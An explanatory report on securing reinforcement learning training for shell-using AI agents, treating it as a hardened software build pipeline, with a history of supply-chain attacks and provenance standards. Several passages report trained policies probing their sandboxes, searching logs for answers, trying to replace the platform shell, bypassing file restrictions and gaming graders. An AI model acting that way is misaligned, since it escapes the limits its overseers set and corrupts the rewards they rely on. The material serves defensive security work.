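# Treating reinforcement learning training infrastructure as a hardened build pipeline

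## How a training run with shell access resembles a software build

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. AI developers use this method to turn large language models into agents that type commands into a shell (the text interface to a computer), edit files, install software packages and sometimes contact other machines over a network. Every attempt therefore needs a computer to run on, and a large developer needs hundreds of thousands of computers at once.

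Software companies have long run similar systems. A build pipeline combines source code with code from elsewhere to produce the program that people install. Whoever controls the pipeline controls the program, so attackers have targeted build systems, and engineers have responded by isolating them and keeping signed records of what they do. Many of these defences look reusable for training. Google (2023) proposed the comparison early, writing that a training process "can be thought of as a 'build'" and that training data is a kind of dependency. The post dealt with models that learn from data sets. Shell access makes training more like a build, because code now runs on worker machines, but it also adds problems that build engineers never had.

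### One coding task, from image to checkpoint

Google's tutorial for cloud customers, *High-Performance Distributed RL on GKE Standard*, trains a small language model on a single bug in Django, a Python web framework. The bug comes from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects, each with tests that show whether a fix works. Each attempt to fix the bug runs its commands in its own sandbox, an isolated computer that may be real or virtual. Before training starts, the engineer prepares an image, a frozen file system that holds Django's code and the packages it needs. Google's cluster software starts ten sandboxes from this image and keeps them ready, so that an attempt can claim one in under 200 milliseconds.

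Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it chooses actions. In the tutorial, the policy receives the bug report and the faulty file, and replies with a shell script. The training software runs the script in a sandbox for at most 60 seconds and reads its exit code, the number a program returns to signal success or failure. A script that ends without an error earns a reward of 1, a script that fails earns 0.1, and a reply with no script earns 0. The component that assigns a reward to each finished attempt is called the grader. The tutorial's grader is a crude teaching aid that would give the full reward to a script that ended without an error but left the bug in place.

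Rigorous graders check a model's work by running tests. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, describes this approach as learning scored by a program, such as a unit test, where older methods used a learned model of human preferences. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a training system for coding agents in which a task consists of a problem statement, a code repository set up to run, and a test program that checks the result. Over many turns, the policy reads files, runs commands, reads the output, edits the code and runs the commands again. When it stops, the test program examines the final state of the repository and returns 1 or 0. A rollout is one such attempt, with all its actions and their results. The environment is everything the rollout runs against: files, software, services, task text and grader.

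Training then uses the reward to update the model. Du and colleagues have the policy attempt each task several times and compare the attempts. Attempt *i*, with reward *r*ᵢ, receives an "advantage" based on this comparison.

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + 0.000001).

If two attempts out of eight pass the tests, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The trainer, the software that updates the model, makes the policy's text from the successful rollouts more probable and its text from the failed ones less probable. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing to the update. The trainer then sends the updated weights (the numbers that make up the model) to the servers that generate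 the next rollouts, and the loop starts again.

From time to time the trainer saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that point in training. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), explains that checkpoints are saved so engineers can resume from the last one if a long run crashes or goes wrong. Engineers can also train a checkpoint further or put it into a product.

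Evaluation runs use much of the same machinery as training runs. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the sandbox platform of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, where an evaluation also starts sandboxes and scores rollouts. Those scores measure the model without updating its weights, whereas what a policy does in a training run can change its later behaviour. A policy can do just as much damage to the machines around it during an evaluation as during training.

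### What happens in a software build

*Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) defines a build as any transformation of inputs into outputs. The inputs are source code, dependencies (packages that other people wrote), tools and configuration files. The process consists of the build scripts, their options, and the environment of the operating system and its devices. The outputs are programs, packages or images.

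In a typical software build, a developer adds a change to the source repository, and a build service starts a worker, which is a machine or container reserved for the job. The worker fetches the source and its dependencies, compiles the code, and runs the project's tests. If the tests pass, the service publishes the result, called an artifact, in a registry from which others download it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a specification for securing this process, models the worker's job as a series of arbitrary steps that the build service's customer controls and that may include fetching more dependencies.

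Reading the source code is not enough to establish what a finished artifact contains. Arko and Asad point out that a compromised worker can insert code during compilation while the repository stays clean. Someone with privileged access can alter the compiler or stored dependencies, and someone with registry access can swap the artifact after the build. In each case, the release looks normal from outside.

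### The two processes side by side

| Software build | Training run | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Sources and dependencies | Task text and image, with the packages inside | Software may write the tasks and prepare the images |
| Build worker | Sandbox | A worker follows a script; the policy decides on each command as it goes |
| Compiler | Trainer | The compiler runs on the worker; the trainer runs elsewhere and learns from rollouts |
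| Tests | Grader | A failed test stops a release; a low reward changes the weights |
| Released artifact | Checkpoint | The updated weights choose the commands in the next round |

Chaudhuri and colleagues already compared the training process to a build, the data sets and training code to the build's sources and dependencies, and the model to the finished package. Their comparison doesn't include a worker that executes the model's own commands, because a model that learns from a data set issues none. Reinforcement learning adds the sandbox and the grader, and most of the security problems start there.

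The analogy in the top row of the table is weaker than it looks, because not all of DeepSeek's environments meet SLSA's definition of a source. SLSA's *Build* terminology defines a source as something "directly authored or reviewed by persons", and the chain of records ends there because a person has vouched for it. Huang and colleagues write that making environments by hand would be impractical at the necessary scale, so agents prepare them. An agent sets up a sandbox interactively, and the platform saves the state as a reusable environment. An auditor who traced such an environment to its origin would often find another model's rollout. An internal system does check the environment's quality. The agents that build environments also use separate accounts from the agents that later attempt the tasks, and the platform removes leftover files so that reference answers are not left in the environment.

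The compiler row matters for a different reason, which is that network isolation does not protect the trainer from the content of the rollouts. DeepSeek keeps its training servers and sandboxes on separate networks, with one gateway as the only permitted path between them, because the sandboxes execute untrusted code. This protects the trainer from direct attack, but the rollouts still have to cross the gateway because the trainer learns from them.

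Build services are also seldom described at the scale that Huang and colleagues report. One unit of DeepSeek's platform has about 160 machines and serves about 3 million sandboxes a day, with a peak of about 380,000 running at once, or some 2,400 per machine. The daily average is about 35 new sandboxes a second, but the platform sustains more than 5,000 a second because training jobs request them in bursts of up to 32,000. Half of the containers in a sample lived longer than 17 minutes, and one in a hundred lived longer than three hours. At this scale, nobody can monitor the sandboxes by eye, and a defence that adds a few seconds to each start creates noticeable overhead.

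### Four ways a run goes wrong

*Supply Chain Insecurity* (2024) summarises SLSA as sorting threats to software into source, build and dependency threats. In all three, someone changes what goes into an artifact or how a system makes it. Training runs face these threats too, but harm can also start inside the sandbox and spread outward or sideways.

An attacker can poison a training run's inputs by altering an image, package, task or test before the rollout begins. Tests need as much protection as code, since a tampered test rewards the policy for the wrong behaviour. Inputs can also go bad without an attacker. Du and colleagues observed environment faults that made the reward independent of the policy's actions, and Huang and colleagues warn that a package mirror outage can make rollouts fail and so corrupt the reward. LEGO-RL gives rollouts that end in an execution failure a weight of zero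 in training. This filter works for crashes, but it would miss a tampered test that runs without an error.

The policy can also reach outside the sandbox, because many tasks need some network access, if only to install packages. The rules for this access vary widely. The Django tutorial leaves the whole internet open except for the cloud provider's metadata server, from which a program could obtain the machine's access credentials. DeepSeek sets rules for each task. A rollout might be allowed to contact the public Python package registry but not the JavaScript one. Policies there still scanned for reachable mirrors and used package services to find existing versions of the code they had to write themselves, so network access can spoil a task even when the policy contacts only allowed addresses.

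Rollouts can interfere with each other or with the grader. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that software agents are usually trained with one container per task. Containers on the same machine share a kernel, the core of the operating system, whereas stronger sandboxes give each rollout its own virtual machine. On DeepSeek's platform, a policy once ran an ordinary text search across the entire file system, which touched a faulty part of the kernel and crashed it. Other policies searched the platform's logs for leftover answers and tried to replace the shell program that the platform relied on. Rollouts can also interfere with each other through shared services outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that rollouts the company meant to keep apart exchanged messages through a common package server.

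Finally, engineers may be unable to show what ran. After an accident, they need to know which images, packages, network rules and grader a rollout used, and which checkpoints were trained on it. At DeepSeek, the containers alone used 11,266 base images and 102,171 task workspaces in one week. The platform combines these layers when a sandbox starts and can change the network rules during a task, so a list of images would be an incomplete record.

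The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, describes the general form of a record in which a named party attests that a certain process made a model from certain inputs. Build engineers call such a record provenance. For a training run with shell access, the inputs would have to include the environments, and the process would have to include the rollouts. Even a full record may be of little use if anyone could have written it. Arko and Asad remark that ordinary build logs and release notes "prove only that some system made a statement". Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) find the same gap in AI, where developers rarely use cryptography to tie claims about training data, code and build environment to the model.

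### Where the likeness fails

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) drew its own diagram of how developers build a model and judged the supply chain risks "mostly the same" as in software. That is a fair reading for models trained on data sets, with some differences of degree. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that tools for tracking data versions are immature, that training often proceeds by improvised steps that no script records, and that engineers can feed new data or code into a run in progress. Better tools and stricter habits could narrow all of these gaps, but they would not remove the three further differences that reinforcement learning with a shell adds.

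The commands in a normal build are written beforehand, so a reviewer can read them. In a training run, the model chooses the commands as it searches for reward. SLSA already allows a build to take arbitrary steps, so a good build platform has to withstand hostile customers, which is the best reason to expect its isolation techniques to carry over to training. But a build service faces a determined intruder only occasionally, while a training run generates attempts all day and reinforces whatever obtains the reward. If each of DeepSeek's 3 million daily sandboxes held one rollout, behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance per rollout would appear about three times a day.

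A policy can also keep searching for workarounds after engineers close one off. When DeepSeek's engineers restricted access to certain files, a policy tried to get at the contents through a rarely used file system operation and damaged the file system badly enough to force a shutdown. The policy was looking for an answer, and nothing in the account suggests that it aimed to cause damage. A threat model that covers only malicious people would have missed this behavior.

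A successful breach can also become part of the model. When an intruder compromises a build, engineers can remove the intruder, clean the worker and rebuild from the same sources. In training, the grader may reward the breach, and the trainer then makes the policy more likely to repeat it. Suppose the policy cannot solve a task honestly, but one attempt in eight gets the reward by cheating. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the cheating rollout has an advantage of about 2.6, well above the 1.7 for each success when two of the eight attempts pass. If all eight attempts had failed, the policy would have learned nothing from the group, so cheating is all it can learn from a task it cannot solve honestly.

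OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to one of its research models and found a rising rate of attempts to search for hidden files, inspect network settings and probe the limits of tools. Training reinforced this behaviour, and the company thinks it may have contributed to the model's conduct in later evaluations. A rising rate in one run does not establish how far the habit carries over to other settings. The mechanism needs no special assumption, however, because the trainer is designed to reinforce whatever earned a high score.

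The last difference is that a trained model is harder to inspect than a program. An engineer who suspects a program can disassemble it or compare it with an earlier version to see what changed. Chaudhuri and colleagues call models opaque by comparison because no one can read the weights and predict what the model will do, and testing covers only a small fraction of possible inputs. Comparing two checkpoints shows which weights changed, but not which rollout caused each change. Digital signatures solve a narrower problem. The signing library that Google (2025) launched with partners lets users verify that a model is exactly the one its developers made, but the signature would still be valid if the developers had unknowingly trained the model on corrupted rollouts.

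Engineers also can't easily verify what shaped a checkpoint by repeating the run. With software, an independent party can sometimes rebuild a program from its declared inputs and check that the two copies are identical. Chaudhuri and colleagues consider this much harder for model training, which depends on special hardware and may span several systems, and the cost of a long run discourages attempts. Reinforcement learning adds to the difficulty because the policy generates text partly at random and, in systems such as LEGO-RL, rollouts finish in no fixed order while the trainer is already updating the weights. Engineers therefore need records made during the run as evidence of what shaped a checkpoint.

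## 1984 to 2026: how build systems were compromised

For decades, attackers have exploited the gap between reviewed source code and the finished program. Ken Thompson, who co-wrote the Unix operating system, gave the best-known early account in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, where he explained how he had planted a backdoor that nobody could find in any source file.

### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's test

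A compiler translates source code into a program that a machine can run. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described two changes to the C compiler. The first inserted a backdoor whenever the compiler processed "login", the Unix program that checks passwords, so that login would also accept a password Thompson knew. The second let him hide the first from anyone who read the compiler's source. Whenever the altered compiler processed its own source code, it added both changes to the output. Thompson could then delete them from the source, and anyone who used the installed compiler to build a new one from the clean source would still get both changes.

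Unix users trusted the compiler because they could read its source, but Thompson had altered only the executable. Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015) quotes his moral: "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Thompson added that he could have used an assembler, a loader or hardware microcode just as well, and that such bugs get harder to detect at lower levels. Paul Karger and Roger Schell had described a compiler trapdoor ten years earlier, in a 1974 security study of the Multics operating system for the US Air Force.

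Thompson seems to have used the attack as well as described it. According to *Trusting Trust*, a set of programmer's notes by thaliaarchi, he later confirmed carrying it out internally. A mistake in the backdoor made the compiler grow by one byte each time it compiled itself, and a colleague in another department noticed. That department rebuilt the compiler from assembly code, unintentionally removing the backdoor.

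*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) gives a systematic test for whether a compiler's executable *A* really comes from its source code *s*. The inspector needs *s*, *A* and a second, unrelated compiler *T*.

1. Compile *s* with *T*. Call the result *B*.
2. Compile *s* again, this time with *B*. Call the result *C*.
3. Compare *C* with *A*, bit for bit.

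*B* and *A* will contain different machine code because *T* translates source code differently from *A*. But if *A* has no hidden change, both are translations of the same source and should produce the same output from the same input. *C* should therefore be identical to what *A* would produce from *s*, which is *A* itself. If *A* does contain a hidden change like Thompson's, *C* will lack it and the two will not match.

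The test requires deterministic compilation, since even a timestamp in the output would prevent a match. *T* does not have to be a good compiler, or even a generally trustworthy one, as long as it contains nothing that tampers with *s* or *B*. Wheeler proved the method formally and demonstrated it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small Lisp compiler with a deliberate backdoor. A match shows only that the executable corresponds to the source, so any backdoor in the source will also be in the executable.

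### SolarWinds, Codecov and PyTorch: inputs replaced on the way

SolarWinds, an American company that sells network management software, trusted its build server to compile the files its developers had reviewed. Intruders put malware on that server. When a build of the Orion product began, the malware replaced one source file with a copy containing a backdoor, then restored the original when compilation ended. The backdoor never appeared in the repository, and SolarWinds signed the compiled software. Up to 18,000 customers installed the compromised updates, which the company shipped between March and June 2020. The security company FireEye, itself a victim, exposed the operation that December.

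A reproducible build gives bit-for-bit the same output when repeated from the same inputs. With one, a second machine could have revealed the swap, and SolarWinds later rebuilt its pipeline around such comparisons. The second machine has to be independent, because two servers with the same malware would produce matching outputs. In a training run, the equivalent target is a long-lived machine that prepares or scores many rollouts. Malware there could replace a test file just before the grader runs and restore it afterwards.

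In 2021, an intruder compromised customers' builds through Codecov, a service that measures how much of a program its tests exercise. Customers' build workers downloaded a script from Codecov and ran it without verifying it. The intruder extracted a credential from a container image that Codecov had made carelessly, and used it to alter the script starting on 31 January. The altered script sent the workers' environment variables, where build systems often keep passwords and keys, to the intruder's server. This continued for two months, until a customer noticed that the script's hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents) didn't match the one Codecov published. HashiCorp, another customer, had to replace the key it used to sign its releases.

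An automatic hash check would have stopped the script before it ran. A hermetic build, which has no network access and uses only inputs declared and fixed beforehand, would also have stopped it. A training platform is open to the same attack if its sandboxes download a setup script each time they start.

PyTorch, a library that many AI developers use to train models, publishes a nightly test version. In 2022 the nightly version required a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept on its own package index. Someone uploaded another package with that name to PyPI, the public Python index. The installation tool checked both indexes and preferred the public copy, a failure called dependency confusion. From 25 to 30 December, people who installed the nightly version on Linux received a program that collected files from their machines, including SSH keys, which grant access to other computers.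 The program sent the files out inside domain name lookups, which many firewalls let through.

The installation tool identified the package only by its name. PyTorch could have prevented the substitution by tying each name to one index, or by listing the expected hash of every package. Many training platforms use a package proxy, an internal server that fetches and stores packages so that sandboxes need not contact public registries. If the proxy merges a private index with a public one, it can likewise serve the wrong package to every rollout.

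### xz and Ultralytics: test files and caches

The xz compression library is part of nearly every Linux system, and in early 2024 it had two maintainers. One of them, known only as Jia Tan, had spent more than two years contributing useful work and gaining the other's trust. Jia Tan stored a backdoor in the repository, disguised as deliberately damaged compressed files for the library's tests. The build script that extracted the backdoor and linked it into the library appeared only in the release archive that Linux distributions download, so a reviewer who read the repository would have seen the binary files but nothing that used them.

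On some distributions, the SSH server, which handles remote logins, loads this library, and the backdoor would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on the machine. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor in March 2024 while investigating why logins took about half a second longer than usual. By then it had reached test versions of several distributions but not the stable releases of the major ones.

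Reproducible builds would not have helped, because two honest builders starting from the same archive would have produced the same backdoored library. The missing safeguard was a check that the archive matched the repository, or a rule that distributions build directly from the repository. Keeping test data out of the release build would also have prevented the disguised files from affecting the library. Task images for coding agents contain thousands of similar test fixtures, the data files that tests load. A tampered fixture could change what the grader rewards without any change to the code.

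Ultralytics makes a popular library for image recognition. In December 2024 attackers proposed a change to its repository with commands hidden in the branch name, and an automated workflow executed them. This workflow could not publish releases, but it could write to a cache used by the workflow that did. The attackers poisoned the cache, and the next release included a program that mined cryptocurrency on users' machines, although the source code in the repository was still clean. After the project withdrew the bad versions, the attackers published two more within days, using an old upload token that nobody had revoked.

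The release workflow trusted files that a less privileged job could write. Separate caches would have stopped the first malicious releases, and revoking the token would have stopped the later ones. Proof of where the software came from would have helped little at first, because the project's genuine release process had built the malicious package. A training cluster has the same weakness if rollouts can write to a cache of packages or images that other rollouts read. OpenAI has since had to deal with a poisoned image cache.

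### tj-actions and the npm worm: tags and tokens

GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated builds, lets projects reuse steps that other people wrote. A project usually refers to such a step by a tag, such as "v35", which the step's owner can move to another version. In March 2025 an attacker with a stolen token moved nearly all the tags of tj-actions/changed-files, a step that more than 23,000 repositories used, to one malicious version. That version copied secrets from the worker's memory into the build log, which anyone could read if the repository was public.

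StepSecurity, a company that monitors builds, spotted the attack because workers contacted an address that earlier builds had never used. Projects that referred to the step by its commit hash, which identifies one exact version, kept running the old code. Container images also have movable tags, so a training run that pulls an image by tag may give two rollouts different software under the same name.

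In September 2025 a self-spreading program, or worm, called Shai-Hulud appeared on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. When a developer or a build worker installed an infected package, the worm searched the machine for credentials and publicly posted any it found. If it found a token for publishing to npm, it also added itself to other packages the token's owner maintained, which infected more machines. The first wave reached more than 500 packages. A second wave in November ran earlier in the installation process and spread further.

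npm trusted anyone who held a valid token, and many of these tokens lasted for months or covered every package a developer maintained. A token that expires after one release, or that works for a single package, would have given the worm little to spread with. Blocking scripts that run at installation would have stopped it from starting on most machines. Long-lived credentials on training workers would be just as useful to malware of this kind, and a policy searching for a way to earn reward could find them too.

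### LiteLLM and Mercor, March 2026

Several attacks in 2026 hit software that AI developers use every day. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets programs call models from many providers, so it often runs on machines that hold valuable keys. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) confirms that malicious versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 appeared on PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and stayed available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. These versions collected cloud credentials, SSH keys, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a domain that looked like one of LiteLLM's own.

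LiteLLM believes the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner in its build pipeline that other attackers had compromised, and says the attackers "reportedly" got in with stolen credentials. There is firmer evidence that someone uploaded the packages directly to PyPI, bypassing the official pipeline, and that the source repository did not contain the malicious code. LiteLLM then compared the published packages of earlier releases with the matching source and found them clean.

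Users who asked for "litellm" without naming a version accepted whichever version was newest. People who ran the official container image were unaffected, because that image fixes the version of each dependency. Requiring every package to come with a record from the official pipeline would also have exposed the uploads. As with xz, engineers found the attack because they happened to notice a side effect. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* (2026) explains that a bug in the malware made it start copies of itself until the machine crashed. An environment image that a developer built during those 40 minutes could have kept the malicious package long after PyPI removed it.

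One of the victims was Mercor, a company that recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor had confirmed a breach that may have exposed sensitive company and user data. Mercor acknowledged the link to LiteLLM, but the extent of the theft is uncertain. According to The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM*, the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have hundreds of gigabytes of Mercor's data, although earlier reports had tied the LiteLLM attack to another group, TeamPCP. Mercor's spokesperson did not immediately answer questions about the claim.

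Mercor's customers reacted quickly to the breach. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026), citing WIRED, says that Meta paused its work with Mercor. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) adds that OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations, and that the stolen material may have included methods for training leading models. A leak of those methods would be worse for the AI developers than a leak of contractors' personal details. The reported harm was theft, but graders rely on the tasks and scoring guides that suppliers write, so an intruder with write access to a supplier's systems could change what a model learns.

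### LiteLLM again, October 2026

After March, LiteLLM built a new release pipeline with isolated environments and stricter checks, and began signing its container images. On 21 October this pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traced the intrusion to a mistake made five months earlier.

On 27 May someone at LiteLLM committed a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to an experimental platform on which AI agents wrote code changes and submitted them for review. Staff noticed quickly, removed the file from the repository's history and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. On 10 October an attacker used it to enter the platform and found an unrestricted GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's whole organisation.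 The token gave full control of every repository, although the agents only needed permission to propose changes.

The attacker then ran workflows on temporary branches to steal two engineers' tokens, and deleted the records of those runs within minutes. *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain* (Zanki, 2026) reported that the security company Socket still found signs of the workflows. The attacker tried to change the release pipeline through the normal review process, but the change wasn't approved. The attacker used the owner's token to switch off the restriction and pointed the pipeline at a repository named "Berri-AI/litellm", which differs from the genuine "BerriAI/litellm" only by a hyphen.

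A release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed this rule that week to publish fixes faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker had two engineers' tokens. Jensen and Wang point out that the original rule would not have stopped someone with the owner's token, who could have removed it.

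The malicious package stayed on PyPI for about an hour and 40 minutes. The container images took longer to remove, because LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to the registry. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens and Hijack Release* (2026) lists the image tags the company had to delete or point back to clean images. The tags included "latest" and "main-stable", so a user who asked for the stable version could have received the malicious one.

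The two LiteLLM attacks call for different defences. In March, checking for the official pipeline's signature would have caught the packages, which had never passed through that pipeline. In October the signature was genuine, but a build record might have exposed the release if it listed the repository the pipeline fetched its source from and users checked that name against the one they expected. Revoking the key in May would have been simpler, and a token that could only propose changes would have kept the intruder out of the release process. Training infrastructure that lets agents edit shared code also needs tokens limited in this way. If a rollout could reach an owner's token, the policy would gain control of the repositories from which engineers build its environments and graders.

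### Three more attacks on AI packages in 2026

In May, researchers at Aikido Security discovered a coordinated attack that they called Mini Shai-Hulud, after the earlier worm. According to LiteLLM's incident reports, it involved more than 170 malicious npm packages and two on PyPI. One of the PyPI packages was a version of "mistralai", the client library of the French AI company Mistral, and its malware ran when a program imported the library. LiteLLM was not affected because it contacts Mistral's service directly, without the library, so leaving out a dependency can also be a defence. A training run is exposed to the same kind of attack when its image includes packages that its tasks never use.

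In September attackers compromised packages from MemTensor, which makes memory software for AI agents. The Hacker News' *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026) describes a program that looked for credentials to cloud services, package registries and source code. Users had trusted the publisher's name. Pinning the version and its hash would have protected anyone who already had a clean copy, but a package proxy that automatically fetches the newest release would have served the malicious version to every sandbox that requested the package.

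Two malicious versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building AI agents, followed on PyPI in November. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* found that they searched for secrets from Microsoft's cloud and GitHub's build service. According to The Hacker News' *Attackers Compromise Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials* (2026), the code used a feature that lets packages run code whenever Python starts. Any Python program on the machine would therefore set off the theft, even if it did not use the framework. Pinning package versions would have helped here too, as would keeping secrets off the worker. In a sandbox where the grader's tests run in Python, such a package would start with them and could interfere with their result.

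### Models that write environments for later models

The package attacks of 2026 mostly aimed to steal credentials. Thompson's compiler shows a different danger for training, because it passed a hidden fault on to the compilers built with it. A model that writes training environments for the next model could pass on a fault in a similar way, and DeepSeek's agents already help write such environments.

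Suppose a model that writes training environments tends to produce tests that miss a certain shortcut. The next policy trained in those environments earns reward for taking the shortcut and may learn to treat it as a correct solution. When that policy later writes environments, its tests may miss the same shortcut. An engineer who inspected the training code would find nothing wrong with it, as with Thompson's clean source, because the fault would be in the weights and in the environments they produce.

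None of the attacks from SolarWinds to LiteLLM worked this way, and the comparison with Thompson is imperfect. His compiler copied its changes exactly, whereas training passes on habits unreliably, so a fault could fade after one generation or grow stronger. Engineers can also read the tests a model writes much more easily than compiled code. But they are unlikely to read many of them at the scale of DeepSeek's platform, and they can easily overlook a test that the model should have written but didn't.

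A developer could adapt Wheeler's method to check a grader by asking an unrelated model to write a second one for the same task. The two graders would never match bit for bit, so the developer would have to run both on the same finished solutions and examine each solution on which they disagree. This would reveal a shortcut that only one grader accepts. It would miss any shortcut that both accept, which is a real possibility if one model learned from the other's output or if both learned from the same public code. Wheeler's second compiler had to be free of the first one's backdoor for the same reason. The check is also weaker than Wheeler's, because his proof covers everything the compiler does, whereas agreement on a thousand solutions guarantees nothing about the next one.

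Engineers removed Thompson's backdoor by rebuilding the compiler from assembly code that the altered compiler had not produced. The nearest equivalent in training would be a set of environments that people wrote and checked by hand and that no model has edited. Even a set far too small to train on could be useful for testing each new model before it writes environments for the next model.

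## 2013 to 2026: hermetic builds, provenance and the SLSA levels

Wheeler's test needs a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input. In 2013 most software builds did not meet this condition, because they wrote the date, the machine's name or the order of files on disk into the finished program. That year developers at the Tor Project, which makes a browser for anonymous web use, and at Debian, a Linux distribution, began removing these differences so that outsiders could check official releases. Google's internal system, Binary Authorization for Borg, instead checks where a program came from before letting it run on the company's servers. Most of the public standards came after the SolarWinds attack of 2020.

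### Fixing the inputs and checking the output

A hermetic build controls all its inputs. Under SLSA's *Requirements*, an early draft of the specification, engineers had to declare every step, source and dependency in advance, using references that always point to the same content, and run the build without network access. These references are usually cryptographic digests, or hashes, like the one that exposed the altered Codecov script. Changing a single byte of a file changes its digest.

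Bazel, a build tool that Google released in 2015, lets engineers record the expected digest of each file a project downloads, and stops the build if a file doesn't match. It also splits a build into steps with declared input files, and computes a digest over each step's command and inputs. If Bazel has already run a step with the same digest, it reuses the stored result. Undeclared inputs can still affect the build, because by default a step may use whichever C compiler is on the machine. For a hermetic build, engineers have to declare the compiler too.

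Nix, a package manager, is stricter. It computes a digest from a package's source, build script, compiler and dependencies, and puts that digest in the name of the directory where it stores the package. Changing any input therefore creates a new directory and leaves the old package unchanged. *SLSA compliance*, an account by the security company Fluid Attacks of its own pipeline, explains that Nix cuts builds off from the network, outside environment variables and other paths in the file system. Nix makes an exception for steps that download files, but the engineer must declare the digest of the result beforehand.

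A build can be hermetic without being reproducible. If an engineer builds a task image with the network off, from packages with fixed digests, but the build tool stamps each file with the current time, two runs will produce different images. A script that downloads a file from a website isn't hermetic, but it may give identical output for months, until someone replaces the file. Fixing the inputs protects a build from later changes to what it uses, while reproducibility lets a second party repeat the build to find out whether someone interfered with the first one.

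SLSA distinguishes a build that could be repeated from a "verified reproducible" one, whose result two or more independent platforms have confirmed. The current specification lets a verifier record this as a property of an artifact. Neither fixed inputs nor matching outputs would protect a training run from a bad package that an engineer had declared as a dependency. Pinning the digest of the malicious LiteLLM release of March 2026, for example, would install the same malware in every sandbox.

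### in-toto and Sigstore

A digest identifies a file but not who made it or how. The in-toto framework, which began at New York University, records this by having the person or machine responsible for each step in producing the software sign a statement about it. The statement lists the digests of the files that went into the step and of those that came out. The project's owner signs a plan, called a layout, which lists the steps, who may perform each one and how files should pass between them. Anyone who receives the software can then check the statements against the layout. in-toto's stated aim is to show users "what steps were performed, by whom and in what order".

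A layout for xz could have enforced the missing check that the release archive matched the repository. But Jia Tan, as a maintainer, might have been able to change the layout too. It would have been safer for the Linux distributions that downloaded the archive to run the check themselves.

in-toto's later format allows signed statements about anything, from test results to code reviews. Such a statement is an attestation: a signed claim about an artifact or machine that another party can check. Witness, an open-source tool that Pogorelec (2026) describes in *Witness*, signs each build step and rejects artifacts that break a signed policy. A training team could use the same method to require separate statements from the system that built a task's image, the system that tested its grader and the person who approved it.

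All of these signatures need keys, and people handle keys badly. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, let developers sign uploads with a long-lived key, but few did, probably because managing the key was tedious and error-prone. Sigstore, a free signing service that began in 2021, removes most of that work. The signer's software creates a new key pair and proves the signer's identity through an existing login, such as the one a build service gives to each job. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties the key to that identity for about ten minutes. The software signs the artifact, records the signature in a public log that nobody can edit undetected, and deletes the private key.

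There is no long-lived signing key to steal, and a project's owners can search the log for signatures they did not make, though the log helps only if somebody monitors it. The log also reveals names and times, which an AI developer may not want to publish for its training environments. SLSA allows a timestamping service instead where a public log is unsuitable, and a developer could also run a private log.

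Sigstore establishes which identity signed an artifact, but an intruder may control that identity. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, points out that the first malicious Ultralytics releases had valid attestations and the later batch had none. Investigators used this difference to tell the two intrusions apart, so the attestations helped them reconstruct the attack but did not prevent it.

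Nesbitt also found that attestations contain different information depending on the registry. npm's provenance names the source repository, commit and build workflow, whereas PyPI's usual attestation records which approved publisher uploaded the file. A package proxy that accepts "any valid attestation" would treat the two as equal.

### What each SLSA level requires and leaves open

SLSA first appeared as a draft in June 2021, and a stable version 1.0 followed in April 2023. The specification uses in-toto's format and adds requirements for what the statements must contain and how well the platform must protect them. Its levels describe how much a user can rely on a build's provenance.

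Level 0 has no requirements. It suits a developer who builds and tests a program on one machine, and gives nobody else any assurance.

Level 1 requires the platform to produce provenance automatically. The record must identify the artifact by its digest and list the builder, the build process and the main inputs. This catches honest mistakes, such as building a release from a commit that isn't in the official repository. Nobody has to sign the record, so an attacker can write a false one.

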